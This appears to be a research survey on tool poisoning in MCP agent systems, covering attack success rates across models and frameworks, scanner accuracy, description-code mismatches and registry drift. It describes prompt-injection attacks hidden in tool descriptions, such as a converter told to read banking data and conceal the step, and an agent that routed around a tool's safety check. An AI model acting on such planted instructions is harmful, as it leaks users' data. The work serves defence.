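Huang and colleagues' experiment can't establish their conclusion that the choice of application matters more than the choice of model, because it didn't hold the model constant. Cursor chose among several models by default, Gemini CLI ran Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Langflow ran Claude Opus 4. Claude Desktop did well largely because its model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused to cooperate, which they classify as protection by the model.

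Some individual results also mean less than they seem to. Gemini CLI and Claude Code passed the link test because they run in a text terminal, which can't display such a link. Cursor and Cline ran the remote script when explicitly told to, which is a less serious failure than acting on a tool description alone.

The application made some difference. Claude Desktop and Continue fully blocked the attempt to read private files, but Claude Code did not, although all three ran Claude Sonnet 4.5. None of the seven applications checked tool definitions thoroughly, and five did not check them at all.

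### Eighteen models in twelve frameworks

Shaikh and Montaruli separated the model's effect from that of the software around it. Developers often build agents with a framework, a library that connects a model to its tools. The researchers tested 45 attack scenarios on 18 models through 11 frameworks and, for comparison, through OpenAI's programming interface with no framework. They ran all 9,720 combinations on 22–24 July 2026.

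Each agent had access to a legitimate server with file and web tools, a malicious server, and a folder containing a planted secret. The tools actually ran, and the researchers checked whether requests reached a web server they controlled. Earlier benchmarks recorded only the calls that models wrote.

Attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the combinations that produced a verdict. The rates for ten of the models show how much this average conceals.

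| Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| GLM-5 | 24.3% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 44.1% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

The planted secret reached the researchers' web server in 255 cases, or 12.1% of the successes. In another 23.0%, the agent contacted that server without sending the secret. In the remaining 64.9%, it made a call the attacker wanted, but the server received no request. Counting only the 255 cases would be too strict, because in 1,067 cases the agent called a tool on the malicious server. In the experiment, this tool recorded the call without forwarding anything, but a real attacker would have received whatever the call contained.

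Direct poisoning through tool descriptions succeeded 27.2% of the time across 26 scenarios. Shadowing succeeded 13.9% of the time, and instructions in annotations succeeded 24.3% of the time. The researchers suggest that models tend not to act on instructions found only in schema fields, but their highest success rate, 51.9%, was for an attack involving a tool's parameters. The figures for shadowing, annotations and parameters each seem to come from one scenario, so they are a weak basis for ranking the methods.

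None of the frameworks inspected descriptions, and nine of the 12 configurations had success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. The other three differed for incidental reasons. Pydantic AI's rate was 16.6% because of its rule on duplicate names. AG2's was 4.6%, mainly because it seldom completed the outgoing calls that the model requested. The rate for smolagents was 34.4%. It presents tools to the model as program code, which the researchers think bypasses safety training based on the usual format.

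These averages hide large differences for individual models. Llama 4 Maverick's success rate varied by 36.5 percentage points among the nine similar configurations, and the median variation across all models was 10.2 points. So Huang and colleagues were right that the surrounding software can matter, even though the gap between the best and worst models is larger.

A low attack success rate doesn't always mean that a model recognizes attacks. The study didn't measure how well each model completed tasks without an attack, so a model that uses tools badly could appear safe. This may explain why DeepSeek-R1 had an attack success rate of 3.6% in this study but 70.9% in MCPTox. The two studies also used different attacks and definitions of success, so the difference between the rates is not evidence that the model improved.

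In some runs with Claude Fable 5, the provider's content filter blocked the request before the model produced any output. The researchers excluded these runs from the attack success rate. Counting them as successful attacks would raise the rate to 13.5%, but that would make little sense because a blocked request leaks nothing. The study included no Gemini model and no OpenAI model newer than GPT-5.5.

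### Can training solve the problem?

One proposed solution is *instruction ranking*, or training a model to prioritize instructions by their source. The application developer's instructions rank first, the user's second, and text from tools or web pages last. When instructions conflict, the model should follow the one from the higher-ranked source.

The best evidence that training can help comes from Anthropic's models. Given the same system prompts and tool definitions, attacks succeeded 12.5% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 and 14.5% against Claude Sonnet 4.5, but less than 2% against the three newer models. The newer models' low rates were not just luck, since Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused 223 times and cited the poisoned description. A year earlier, every model in MCPTox had refused less than 3% of the time.

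This is also evidence against the idea that better models are bound to be more vulnerable. Li and colleagues held that view, and Shaikh and Montaruli still consider it possible, though their own results point to training priorities instead. Mistral's models became more vulnerable between generations, from 21.6% for Mistral Large 2 to 43.7% for Mistral Large 3, while Anthropic's improved. Shaikh and Montaruli think investment in alignment is the most likely reason, but they did not examine how any company trained its models, so the improvement could come from instruction ranking, practice on similar attacks or something else.

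Ranking sources resolves conflicts between instructions, but many poisoned descriptions don't conflict with the user's request. A request to add two numbers is compatible with an instruction to read a file first. The model has to judge whether the extra step serves the user, and the ranking alone doesn't settle that. Ranking should help most when a description contradicts the user, for example by changing the recipient of an email. The 2025 models did worst on attacks of this kind.

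Shaikh and Montaruli make a more fundamental objection, arguing that a model cannot distinguish a user's instruction from an identical one in a tool description without outside information that MCP doesn't provide. They cite a 2026 paper by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian that formalizes this as an impossibility result for agents exposed to prompt injection.

The argument about missing information is too strong for tool definitions, because the host knows which server sent each definition and can label it before the model reads it. But a correct label doesn't solve the whole problem, because the model must still follow a tool's description when using that tool. The calculator attack exploited this by presenting the theft of two files as a requirement of the calculator. Shaikh and Montaruli suggest adding a field to the protocol to separate descriptive text from instructions. That seems unlikely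 to help much if the server fills in the field, since an attacker could mislabel the text.

It is also unclear how well the best models would resist new attacks. The 45 scenarios came from published techniques, and Shaikh and Montaruli acknowledge that some models may have seen similar ones in training. Instructions in Chinese or German that claimed to be a compliance requirement succeeded 66.0% of the time across the models, which suggests that safety training covers English better. Li and colleagues showed that automatically rewritten attacks can defeat models that resist hand-written ones, but they didn't test the newest models. Recognizing an attack doesn't always stop a model from carrying it out, since in four of the ten cases where Claude Sonnet 5 failed, it identified the prompt injection in its output and then made the harmful call anyway.

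Even a very low failure rate leaves some risk when an attacker can try repeatedly. If every attempt had an independent 0.4% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰, or about 33%. Real attempts are not independent, however. When Shaikh and Montaruli repeated the whole experiment, 93.5% of the combinations gave the same result, which suggests that a model tends to fail on particular attacks rather than at random. An untested attack is therefore less likely to succeed on a second try, but the same consistency lets an attacker test descriptions privately on the same model and publish one that works.

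Choosing a resistant model therefore reduces the risk considerably, and Shaikh and Montaruli are right to call it a security decision. But for payments, deletions and access to secrets, the host also needs controls that still work when the model follows the wrong instruction.

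## Reviewing a tool before it is installed

Before an agent uses a new tool, the host can show its definition to the user, a person can read it critically, a scanner can check it, and someone with the source code can compare the definition with the code. These checks catch some poisoned definitions, but current scanners miss many others and wrongly flag legitimate tools. Comparing the definition with the code gives better results, although users of a remote server usually can't see its code.

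### The approval screen

A host may ask for approval when the user connects a server and again before a tool runs. The approval screen may omit text that the model receives, so hosts should show reviewers exactly what the model gets, including the full descriptions of the tool and every argument. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025), a study of malicious servers, recommends that hosts also show the inputs and outputs of each call.

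The inputs matter because a call's arguments can carry stolen data out, as in the calculator demonstration. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026) compared how much of a call's arguments different applications show. It rated Cline high and Cursor low, with Claude Desktop, Claude Code and Gemini CLI in between.

Even a complete screen is useful only if someone reads it. *Beyond the Protocol* (2025) reports interviews with 20 people, most of them researchers, developers or students. Nine admitted that they stopped reading warnings and permission requests closely after the first few uses, and five habitually turned on automatic approval. One participant who worked in security checked the first couple of requests and then approved everything. The same person was the only one to identify every malicious server in another part of the study, so the problem isn't just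 a lack of skill. An agent can call dozens of tools within minutes, and few people will examine each request, whereas a careful review at installation needs their attention only once.

### Four questions for a reviewer

A reviewer can check any tool definition for references to other tools, requests for data the task does not need, instructions for the model to withhold something from the user, and arguments that serve no purpose.

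The weather tool from the earlier example has the description "Return today's weather for one place" and takes a single argument, `location`. A hypothetical currency converter takes an amount, two currencies and some text called `context`. Its description includes instructions for the model to get the user's recent payments from a banking tool, put them in `context`, and leave this step out of its answer.

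| Question | Weather tool | Currency converter |
|---|---|---|
| Does it mention other tools? | No | Yes, a banking tool on another server |
| Does it ask for unnecessary data? | No, a forecast needs a place | Yes, past payments don't affect an exchange rate |
| Does it tell the model to withhold something? | No | Yes, the step that reads the payments |
| Does it add an argument with no function? | No | Yes, `context` plays no part in the conversion |

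The reviewer can reject the converter without seeing its code. The weather tool passes.

Real definitions are often less clear, and some answers should count for more than others. It is hard to think of an honest reason to hide an action from the user, although a developer might reasonably instruct the model not to display a long internal identifier. A mention of another tool is weaker evidence, since some of the harmless descriptions Shaikh and Montaruli collected named other tools on the same server. A mention of a different company's tool is more suspicious. An argument with no function may be left over from an earlier version, and the reviewer can ask the developer to remove it.

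A tool can have a good reason to request some data and still request more than it needs. A restaurant-booking tool has a good reason to ask about allergies, but in an example from *When MCP Servers Attack*, such a tool uses allergies as a pretext for collecting sensitive health data that a booking doesn't require.

The four questions can also miss descriptions that merely promote a tool. *TRUSTDESC* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two popular servers, Context7 and Exa, that both look up programming documentation. Exa's description strongly encourages the model to use it for any coding task and praises the quality of its results. The model may then choose Exa even when the user has asked for Context7. The paper classifies this as a form of tool poisoning. That term seems harsh for advertising, but overriding the user's choice is harmful, so a reviewer should also ask whether a description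 claims priority over alternatives.

### How well people spot malicious servers

The participants in *Beyond the Protocol* also chose servers from a simulated catalogue of 13, four of them malicious. The researchers first asked them to choose servers for a travel-planning agent, without mentioning any danger. Fifteen of the 20 chose at least one malicious server. They chose about three servers on average, and three picked at random would include a malicious one 71% of the time, so they did no better than chance. However, some of the malicious servers may have been especially relevant to travel.

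The researchers then revealed that four servers were malicious and asked the participants to find them. One person found all four and eight found none. In total, the participants made 23 correct identifications out of a possible 80. The six who worked in security found 2.2 each on average, compared with 0.7 for the others.

Most participants relied on the source code, where they looked for file operations, outside connections and deliberately obscure passages. These checks make sense for ordinary software, but they don't reveal an instruction in a tool description. The study didn't give participants a list of questions like the one above, so it shows how people review servers without guidance. It is also a rough measure because it had only 20 participants.

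Registries could review each server once on behalf of all their users. To test whether they did, the same researchers submitted a server to three catalogues, Smithery, MCP.so and Glama, with documentation stating that it simulated malicious behaviour. All three accepted it, and Glama labelled it "safe to use". The suspicious function did nothing harmful, so a code scanner had little to find, but anyone who read the documentation would have known that the server simulated an attack. Fourteen of the 20 participants nevertheless said that star ratings, verified icons or a platform's security assurances could make them more trusting.

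The test took place in 2025, and registries may have improved since. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) mapped existing defences to the parts of an MCP system and found that most protect individual tools, while gaps persist in the protection of hosts and the supply chain.

### Pattern scanners and model-based scanners

A *pattern scanner* compares a definition with a list of rules, each describing wording typical of an attack. It is fast and gives the same result every time, but an attacker can reword the text until no rule matches. A *model-based scanner* uses a language model or a trained classifier to decide whether the text is malicious. It can recognize a paraphrase, but it needs more computation, and a language model's answers may vary between runs. Some scanners combine the two. *MCPGuard* (2025) describes a design that runs simpler checks first, then a classifier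 trained on examples of MCP threats.

*Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Tencent's scanner, AI-Infra-Guard. The scanner uses fixed rules to find software with known vulnerabilities. For MCP servers it uses a language model, because a flaw may depend on what a description means or how data moves through the code. The developers write the model's criteria in ordinary language.

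A model-based scanner is exposed to prompt injection because it reads text that an attacker may have written. A tool description could contain an instruction to report that the tool is safe. AI-Infra-Guard therefore treats everything it examines as untrusted, which lowers the risk but can't remove it, because the scanner's model still has to read the text.

### Measured detection and false-alarm rates

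*When MCP Servers Attack* tested two scanners on 120 malicious servers, ten for each of 12 types of attack. Invariant Labs' mcp-scan, which uses pattern matching and data-flow graphs and can also pin tool definitions, detected only four servers, all with poisoned tool definitions. AI-Infra-Guard, running on GPT-4o, detected many more, including all ten with malicious start-up code, because it also read configuration files and source code. But it caught only four of the ten servers with poisoned tool definitions, the same number as mcp-scan.

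Two later studies tested a Cisco scanner. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) ran it offline with its ten built-in sets of pattern rules on sessions with tampered and untampered servers. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) tested a version that also used a language model as a judge on 130 servers with known code flaws and 130 without.

| Scanner | What it had to find | Caught | False alarms |
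|---|---|---|---|
| mcp-scan | Poisoned tool definitions | 4 of 10 | Not measured |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Poisoned tool definitions | 4 of 10 | Not measured |
| Cisco, pattern rules only | Tampered servers | 15.9% | 16.3% |
| Cisco, with a language model | Servers with code flaws | 26.9% | 24.6% |

In both Cisco tests, the scanner flagged bad servers about as often as good ones, so a flag provided almost no information. The tests were partly unfair, because a scanner that reads only definitions can't be expected to find flaws in code. Many of the tampered servers had changes only in their code, and the servers in the *VIPER-MCP* test had programming errors rather than poisoned descriptions. Still, the results show that a label such as "scanned" means little unless it specifies what the scanner looked for.

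According to *VIPER-MCP*, the false alarms occurred because the language model judged tools by their descriptions and labelled legitimately powerful ones unsafe. A tool that deletes files is dangerous if misused, but its description may be honest. The study's own method traced data through the code and then confirmed each suspected flaw by running the server. It raised no false alarms and missed 7.7% of the flawed servers, although its developers also designed the test. Scanners that read code can still be wrong about particular kinds of flaw. In *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of MCP servers, manual checks confirmed only 38% of the scanner's warnings about insecurely stored secrets.

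In the 2025 test, AI-Infra-Guard took around ten minutes and cost about $0.50 per server. At that time, mcp-scan had to start a local server before it could inspect the definitions, so any malicious start-up code ran before the scan finished. Anyone running such a scan should do it in a sandbox.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a much better scanner would produce mostly false alarms if poisoned tools were rare. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1 tool in 10,000 is poisoned, and that a scanner catches 95% of poisoned tools and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Among a million tools, the results would be as follows.

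| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Honest | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 flagged tools, or 0.94%, are poisoned. The scanner wrongly flags just 1% of clean tools, but there are so many clean tools that these false alarms far outnumber the real attacks. For about half its flags to be correct, its false-alarm rate would have to be roughly 0.01%, the same as the assumed share of poisoned tools.

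The scan would still be useful, because it would cut the number of tools a reviewer has to examine from a million to about 10,000 while keeping 95 of the 100 poisoned ones. A company that checks 50 tools would expect at most one false alarm and could investigate every flag. A registry that checks a million tools would have too many flags to investigate them all, and if it automatically rejected flagged tools, it would reject about 105 harmless ones for each poisoned one.

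With the same figures, five of the 989,906 tools that pass are poisoned, or about 1 in 198,000. That is much lower than the rate of 1 in 10,000 before review, but most tools pass because most are not poisoned.

Nobody knows what share of tools are poisoned. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) collected 67,057 servers from six registries and identified 18 with suspicious descriptions. This suggests that poisoning is rare, although the study's scanner may have missed some cases and a suspicious description isn't always malicious. The share is probably higher among unknown servers that someone is actively promoting. If 1 in 100 tools were poisoned, 49% of the flags from the same invented scanner would be correct.

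### Comparing descriptions with source code

A reviewer who has a tool's code can check whether its description is accurate. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an automated check of this kind on 2,214 servers written in Python.

1. The checker finds the function behind each tool and follows its calls into other functions, up to three levels deep. It also notes sensitive operations such as web requests.
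2. It asks a language model whether the description is consistent with the code.
3. It asks separately whether the description is inconsistent with the code.
4. If the answers differ, a third prompt compares the reasons given for each and decides.

The checker uses both questions because a language model's answer tends to lean toward whatever the question suggests. On 400 tools that people had also labelled, asking about consistency found only 47% of the mismatches. Asking about inconsistency found all of them, but 21% of the tools it flagged were false alarms. The full procedure found 97% of the mismatches, and 4% of the tools it flagged were false alarms. The two answers differed for 38% of the tools.

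The 97% figure is probably too high for ordinary use. Half of the 400 tools came from those the checker had flagged, but it flagged only 11% of the tools it examined. Among the 200 it had passed, people found five mismatches. If that rate holds for all the tools it passed, it missed about 380 mismatches and found about 1,830, or 83% of the total. Five cases are too few for a precise estimate, but the corrected figure is clearly lower than 97%.

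Of the 19,200 tools in the study, 2,170 had no description. The checker flagged 1,907 tools, which is 9.93% of the total and 11.2% of those with a description. The flagged tools came from 775 servers (35%), and a small group of servers, each with at least three mismatches, accounted for 60% of the cases.

In 35.4% of the mismatches, the description included something the code didn't do. Other descriptions gave the wrong function altogether, such as a weather tool that looked up exchange rates. Undeclared side effects made up 24.8% of the total and included some of the most serious cases. One tool supposedly converted PDF files on the user's machine but uploaded them to an outside service. Another was described as repeating a message but also returned a secret key. A trading tool was described as asking for the user's approval before submitting an order, but it submitted the order immediately.

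Shi and colleagues did not try to establish the developers' intentions, and ordinary neglect can explain many of these errors. Developers change code without updating the description, or describe a feature they never finish. A mismatch between description and code is therefore poor evidence of malice, but it can still cause harm. An agent relying on the trading tool to ask for approval has less reason to ask the user itself.

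Existing scanners miss most of these errors. Of the 197 confirmed mismatches among the 400 tools, Snyk's Agent Scan flagged 50 and MCP-Shield flagged 21. Both are designed mainly to detect attacks, not mismatches. Comparing descriptions with code can also miss attacks, because a poisoned description can be accurate. The sentence "read this file before using the tool" instructs the model but makes no claim about the code, so a reviewer has to look for such instructions separately.

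### Replacing the supplied description

TRUSTDESC, a three-stage system by Ye and colleagues, discards the developer's description and writes a new one from the code. Instructions that an attacker put in the original description therefore never reach the model, and the host doesn't need to decide whether they are malicious.

1. **Selecting the code.** It finds the function that runs when the agent calls the tool and collects the code that function can reach. A language model then removes parts that can't run for this tool. In one server, for example, a shared search function can filter papers by year, but the search tool never uses that option, so the new description shouldn't mention it.
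2. **Writing the description.** The system deletes all comments, since an attacker could put instructions there. It shortens long names in the code to 20 characters and filters out promotional words. A language model then writes a summary, a list of functions and an input schema.
3. **Testing the claims.** An agent tries out the claims that it can test, and the system removes any that fail. One draft stated that a spreadsheet tool would add a missing equals sign to a formula. The test produced an error, so the system corrected the description.

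The researchers tested an agent on 208 tasks using 52 tools from 12 servers. It completed 84.1% with the original descriptions and an average of 87.7% with the new ones. The researchers based half of the tasks on the new descriptions, which may have slightly favoured them. Still, replacing the text did not make the tools harder to use. Whichever model wrote the new descriptions, at most two tasks succeeded only with the originals. With Gemini 3 Flash, each description cost $0.013 and took 26 seconds to produce.

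Accurate descriptions also brought an unexpected security benefit. The spreadsheet tool blocked certain unsafe formulas, but its original description didn't mention this. When the tool returned an error, the agent wrote the same formula with a different tool, bypassing the check. The new description included the restriction, so the model could reject the request at the start.

To test the defence against poisoning, the researchers collected seven published examples, five with explicit instructions and two with misleading promotion. They read the new descriptions and found none of the harmful text. They did not run the attacks again, but a model that receives only the new descriptions can't follow instructions that aren't in them.

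An attacker who knows about TRUSTDESC can still choose the names used in the code. The researchers had a language model revise these names over 15 rounds to make one of two equally good tools more attractive. The agent chose the altered tool between 44.7% and 67.4% of the time, where 50% would indicate no effect. This rate did not trend upward, which the researchers take as a sign of resilience. However, an attacker could publish the version from the most successful round, and so may still be able to influence the agent's choice.

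TRUSTDESC needs the source code, so it can't protect users of closed or remote tools. It also assumes that the code isn't malicious, on the grounds that malware scanners can catch such code before installation. That seems optimistic, because in the test of 120 malicious servers, AI-Infra-Guard missed three of the ten that had harmful code inside a tool, and mcp-scan missed all ten. TRUSTDESC is best suited to a registry or company that already has the code and checks it for malware separately.

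### What a clean review cannot show

A tool definition doesn't include the code, so even a perfect reviewer of definitions can miss a malicious server. In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, 52 of the 82 malicious variants left the tool list unchanged.

A clean code scan may mean only that the scanner couldn't read the code. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) tested a code analyser on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. It detected both of the Python servers but none of the seven written in JavaScript, which it couldn't parse properly. One JavaScript server that ran malicious code received a risk score of 0.0, as a safe server might. Running the servers in a sandbox exposed all seven, and the server that had scored 0.0 now scored 65.3 out of 100. A scanner that can't parse a server's code should report "not checked" instead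 of a low score.

Automated sandbox tests also have gaps, because many servers won't start without the right settings or credentials. *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) built, started and called 35 of 91 projects found on GitHub. The rate was higher for dedicated MCP servers, at 28 of 42. Even a server that starts may do nothing of interest until it receives particular arguments or a real user's files.

Reviewing tools individually can also miss dangers that arise when an agent combines them. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a server with one tool that writes files and another that runs commands but refuses dangerous ones. The second tool checks the command but not the contents of a file that the command runs. Someone who can use both tools can therefore write a forbidden operation to a file with the first and run the file with the second. Neither tool's code calls the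 other's, so ordinary code analysis finds no connection between them.

The researchers built an analyser that looks for such combinations within a server. It produced 27,123 reports on 10,121 servers, and 31% of the reports involved more than one tool. They checked a sample by hand and confirmed 19 of 20 reports about combinations and 105 of 130 about single tools. These results are good evidence that the problem is real, but they don't show how many combinations the analyser missed. The analyser also examined one server at a time, while an agent may combine tools from several.

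A review also cannot catch instructions that an attacker later adds to a website the tool reads. One of the four malicious servers in *Beyond the Protocol* relied on such a website.

The server may also change. Some users configure a host to download a local server's code each time it starts. *When MCP Servers Attack* points out that these users can read the code, find it safe, and run a different version the next day.

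## How integrations change after installation, and how often

*Drift* is any change in an integration after a user has approved it. Most drift is ordinary maintenance, such as a corrected description or a new feature. A *rug pull* is drift in which an integration is harmless until users approve it and then becomes malicious. An outsider often can't tell maintenance from a rug pull when a change appears, so a host has to detect every kind of drift to catch rug pulls.

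Estimates of drift depend on whether one counts registry entries or the tools themselves. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) found that about one in eight entries in the official registry changes within 30 days. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined the tools on 515 servers and found that more than half of the original tools had changed or disappeared by the latest version. Neither study reports how often tool descriptions on live servers change in a given month, which would be the most useful figure for judging the risk of tool poisoning.

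### Routes of change

An integration can change in at least six ways, and a client can see some of them much better than others.

| What changes | What a client could see |
|---|---|
| A remote server's operator edits its tool definitions | The new text, which the client can compare with the old text if it kept a copy |
| A local server's package gets an update | The new version number and any change in the definitions |
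| One of the package's dependencies gets an update | Usually nothing, because the package's version and definitions can stay the same |
| A remote server moves to a different web address | The new address, if the client checks the registry again |
| A project gets a new owner | Nothing in the protocol's messages |
| The code changes but the definition does not | Nothing until a call gives a different result, and perhaps not even then |

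The operator of a remote server can edit a tool's definition at any time, and the client receives the new text when it next requests the tool list. Shen and colleagues point out that MCP has no built-in way for a client to verify that a tool is the same as when the user authorized it. To detect changes, the client has to keep its own record. Comparing a new list with that record can still mislead, because the list may depend on permissions. An administrator and an employee can receive different lists even when nothing has changed.

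A local server changes when the user's computer runs a newer package. This can happen without any edit to the user's settings if the launch command names no version, as in an example from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code. An update can also change what the same call does. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) gives the example of *GitHub MCP Server*, which lets agents work with code repositories. When a call to create a repository gave only a name, version 1.3.0 made the repository public and version 1.4.0 made it private. The newer default is safer, but an agent that relies on it would publish private work if someone went back to the older version.

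Most packages rely on other packages, called dependencies, which can change while the main package keeps its version number. In *ProbeID* (2026), reinstalling four servers at their recorded versions changed the behaviour of three tools, possibly because of newer dependencies.

A change of owner is harder to see because the project's name can stay the same. A developer may sell a project, hand it to a volunteer or lose control of an account. A stranger can't claim an abandoned name in the registry directly, but someone who takes over the GitHub account or internet domain behind it can publish under that name.

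A tool's code can change for good or bad reasons while its definition stays the same. Version 0.22.2 of DBHub, a database server, accepted a call that could alter data even in read-only mode, and version 0.22.6 rejects that call. The fix did not show in the input schema, and neither would a change in the opposite direction. Some servers also download part of their code from another site each time they run. Shen and colleagues warn that an attacker who takes over that site can replace the code without publishing a new package.

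### Change notifications and cache lifetimes

The protocol gives clients two ways to keep their tool lists current. Notifications are the older one, although the July 2026 revision changed how clients receive them. The revision also introduced the second, a cache lifetime, which sets how long a client can reuse a list before fetching it again.

According to Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* and its page on tools, a notification works as follows.

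1. The client sends a `subscriptions/listen` request with `toolsListChanged` set to true. A server must not send this kind of notification to a client that hasn't asked for it.
2. The server replies with the types of notification it agrees to send, and the connection stays open.
3. When the list of tools changes, the server sends `notifications/tools/list_changed`.
4. The client discards its copy and requests the list again when it needs it.

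The notification shows that the list has changed but not how. Servers don't have to offer this feature, and those that do are only advised to send the notification.

The server sends a cache lifetime with the tool list in a field called `ttlMs` ("time to live" in milliseconds), and the client can treat the list as current until that time has passed. An example in Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) uses 300,000 milliseconds, or five minutes. Suppose a client receives such a list at 12:00 and the server changes a tool description at 12:02. Without a subscription, the client may keep using the old description until 12:05. After that, it will normally fetch the new one when it next needs the list. A client with a subscription can discard the old copy at 12:02.

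The lifetime is a hint, so a server may change its list before it expires, and a client may fetch the list early or keep using an old one while the server is unreachable. The protocol's Python development kit sends a lifetime of zero unless the developer sets another value, according to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*. With a lifetime of zero, a client may fetch the list every time it needs it.

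McCaffrey (2026) gave practical reasons for the field in the proposal that introduced it, *TTL for List Results*. Notifications over the web need a long-lived connection, which many clients and servers have trouble supporting. Many simple servers also have tool lists that rarely change, so implementing notifications is a lot of work for little benefit.

Most servers don't yet support the new `ttlMs` field. In *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) contacted the same 1,000 remote servers from the registry in October and November 2026. In November, they could tell which generation of the protocol 549 of the servers supported without logging in. Of these, 400 (72.9%) showed support only for the older generation, which doesn't have the field. The sample counts every listed server equally, so the share could be quite different for the servers people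 use most.

### Why a current list may lack consent

Notifications and cache lifetimes help keep the client's tool descriptions in line with the server's, but neither requires the client to tell the user when a description changes. In the five-minute example, a user who approved the server at 12:00 approved it with the old description, and the client may replace that description a few minutes later. A host that wants the user to approve the new text has to add that step itself.

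Faster updates can help an attacker. If a malicious server sends a notification as soon as it changes a description, subscribed clients may fetch the new text almost immediately. McCaffrey's proposal covers a different risk, in which a faulty or malicious server sets a very long lifetime and leaves clients with an outdated list. McCaffrey rates this risk as minimal because clients can ignore the lifetime hint. That seems reasonable, and the outdated list may be better for consent, since it is the one the user approved. But a client with an old list also misses corrections to a faulty description.

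An attacker can also omit the notification, or set a long lifetime to discourage clients from checking. Notifications can therefore help a client find legitimate changes, but to find malicious ones, it has to fetch the list on its own schedule and compare it with what the user approved.

Clients respond to notifications in different ways. According to Anthropic, Claude Code automatically refreshes a server's tools when it receives one. This is convenient, but it can add new text to the model's input mid-session. A user on Cursor's forum reported that Cursor's command-line program ignored notifications until the session restarted, which delays both new features and new text. Neither approach involves asking the user for consent.

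With an optional cache, Claude Code can load a server's tool list from an earlier session and connect to the server only when Claude first calls one of its tools. Claude may therefore choose a tool based on its saved description when the server is already running newer code.

### How often registry entries change

Bharti measured drift using saved copies of the official registry. A program downloaded the registry every four hours and kept a copy whenever something had changed, which produced 120 observations over 88.6 days, from 30 April to 28 July 2026. During that time the registry grew from 3,510 to 18,966 active servers.

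For each entry, Bharti computed one hash of the whole entry and another of only its description. A hash is a short code calculated from a piece of text, and in practice any edit to the text changes the code. The description is a blurb of at most 100 characters that introduces the server in the catalogue, and is separate from the tool descriptions that models read.

Of the 18,748 servers with enough observations, 75.2% never changed. The following table gives the share that changed at least once within each period.

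| Period | Any part of the entry | Description only |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 11.9% | 3.3% |
| 60 days | 16.3% | 5.5% |
| 89 days | 19.1% | 6.9% |

The 30-day result for whole entries is the most reliable because three separate periods gave similar figures (11.4%, 11.9% and 12.3%). The 89-day result is based on servers that were already in the registry near the start of the study, when the registry was much smaller, so it is better as a sign of the trend than as a precise estimate.

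The busiest 5% of servers accounted for 61% of all changes, and 350 servers changed at least ten times. Servers also changed less often as they aged. Among the 5,594 that Bharti could follow from their first week to their tenth, the rate fell from 20.2 to 6.9 changes per 1,000 servers per day. Someone who installs a server soon after its publication should therefore expect more changes than the overall averages.

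### Why the daily rate gives the wrong answer

On a typical day, 1.465% of entries changed. It is tempting to convert this into a monthly figure by assuming that every entry has the same chance of changing each day. The chance that an entry stays the same for one day would be 1 − 0.01465, and its chance of staying the same for 30 days would be that number multiplied by itself 30 times. The expected share of changed entries would then be:

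1 − (1 − 0.01465)³⁰ = 0.358, or 35.8%

The measured share was 11.9%, a third of the predicted share. Over 89 days the gap was wider, with 73.1% predicted and 19.1% measured.

The formula fails because the same servers change repeatedly. If one server in a registry of 100 changed every day and the other 99 never did, the daily rate would be 1%. The formula would then predict that 26% of servers had changed after 30 days, when only one had. The real registry shows the same pattern to a lesser degree, with 15,805 changes coming from 4,652 servers.

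A registry operator estimating how many changes it must process each day needs the number of changes, including repeats. A company that reviewed 100 servers a month ago can use the 11.9% figure to estimate how many of those entries are now out of date, and can expect about 12.

### Which entries to check again

A few servers account for most of the changes, so it seems sensible to review those servers most often. Bharti tested this policy by ranking servers by how often they had changed in the first part of the study, then checking how many of the later changes came from the top 5%.

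The top 5% of the ranking included 26% to 29% of the known servers whose entries later changed in any way, and 19% to 22% of those whose descriptions changed. These shares are four to six times what random selection would find, but a reviewer who checked only the top 5% would still miss about four in five of the known servers whose descriptions changed.

Past changes help predict whether a server's description will change again. Servers whose description had changed in the first half of the study had a 13.8% chance of changing it again in the second half, compared with 2.8% for the others. But only about 5% of servers had an earlier change. At these rates, roughly 34 of 1,000 known servers would change their description in the second half, and only about 7 of those would have changed it before.

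| Earlier change of description? | Servers | Chance of a new change | Expected to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 50 | 13.8% | 7 |
| No | 950 | 2.8% | 27 |

Checking all 50 servers with an earlier change would find 7 of the 34 new changes, or about 20%. The other 27 come from the remaining 950 servers, which are each much less likely to change but far more numerous. Checking more servers wouldn't improve the ranking, because none of the remaining servers has a recorded change and their order is therefore arbitrary.

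The ranking also leaves out servers that joined the registry after it was made, and these servers account for roughly half of all description changes. When Bharti included them, the top 5% covered only 9% to 12% of the servers whose descriptions changed.

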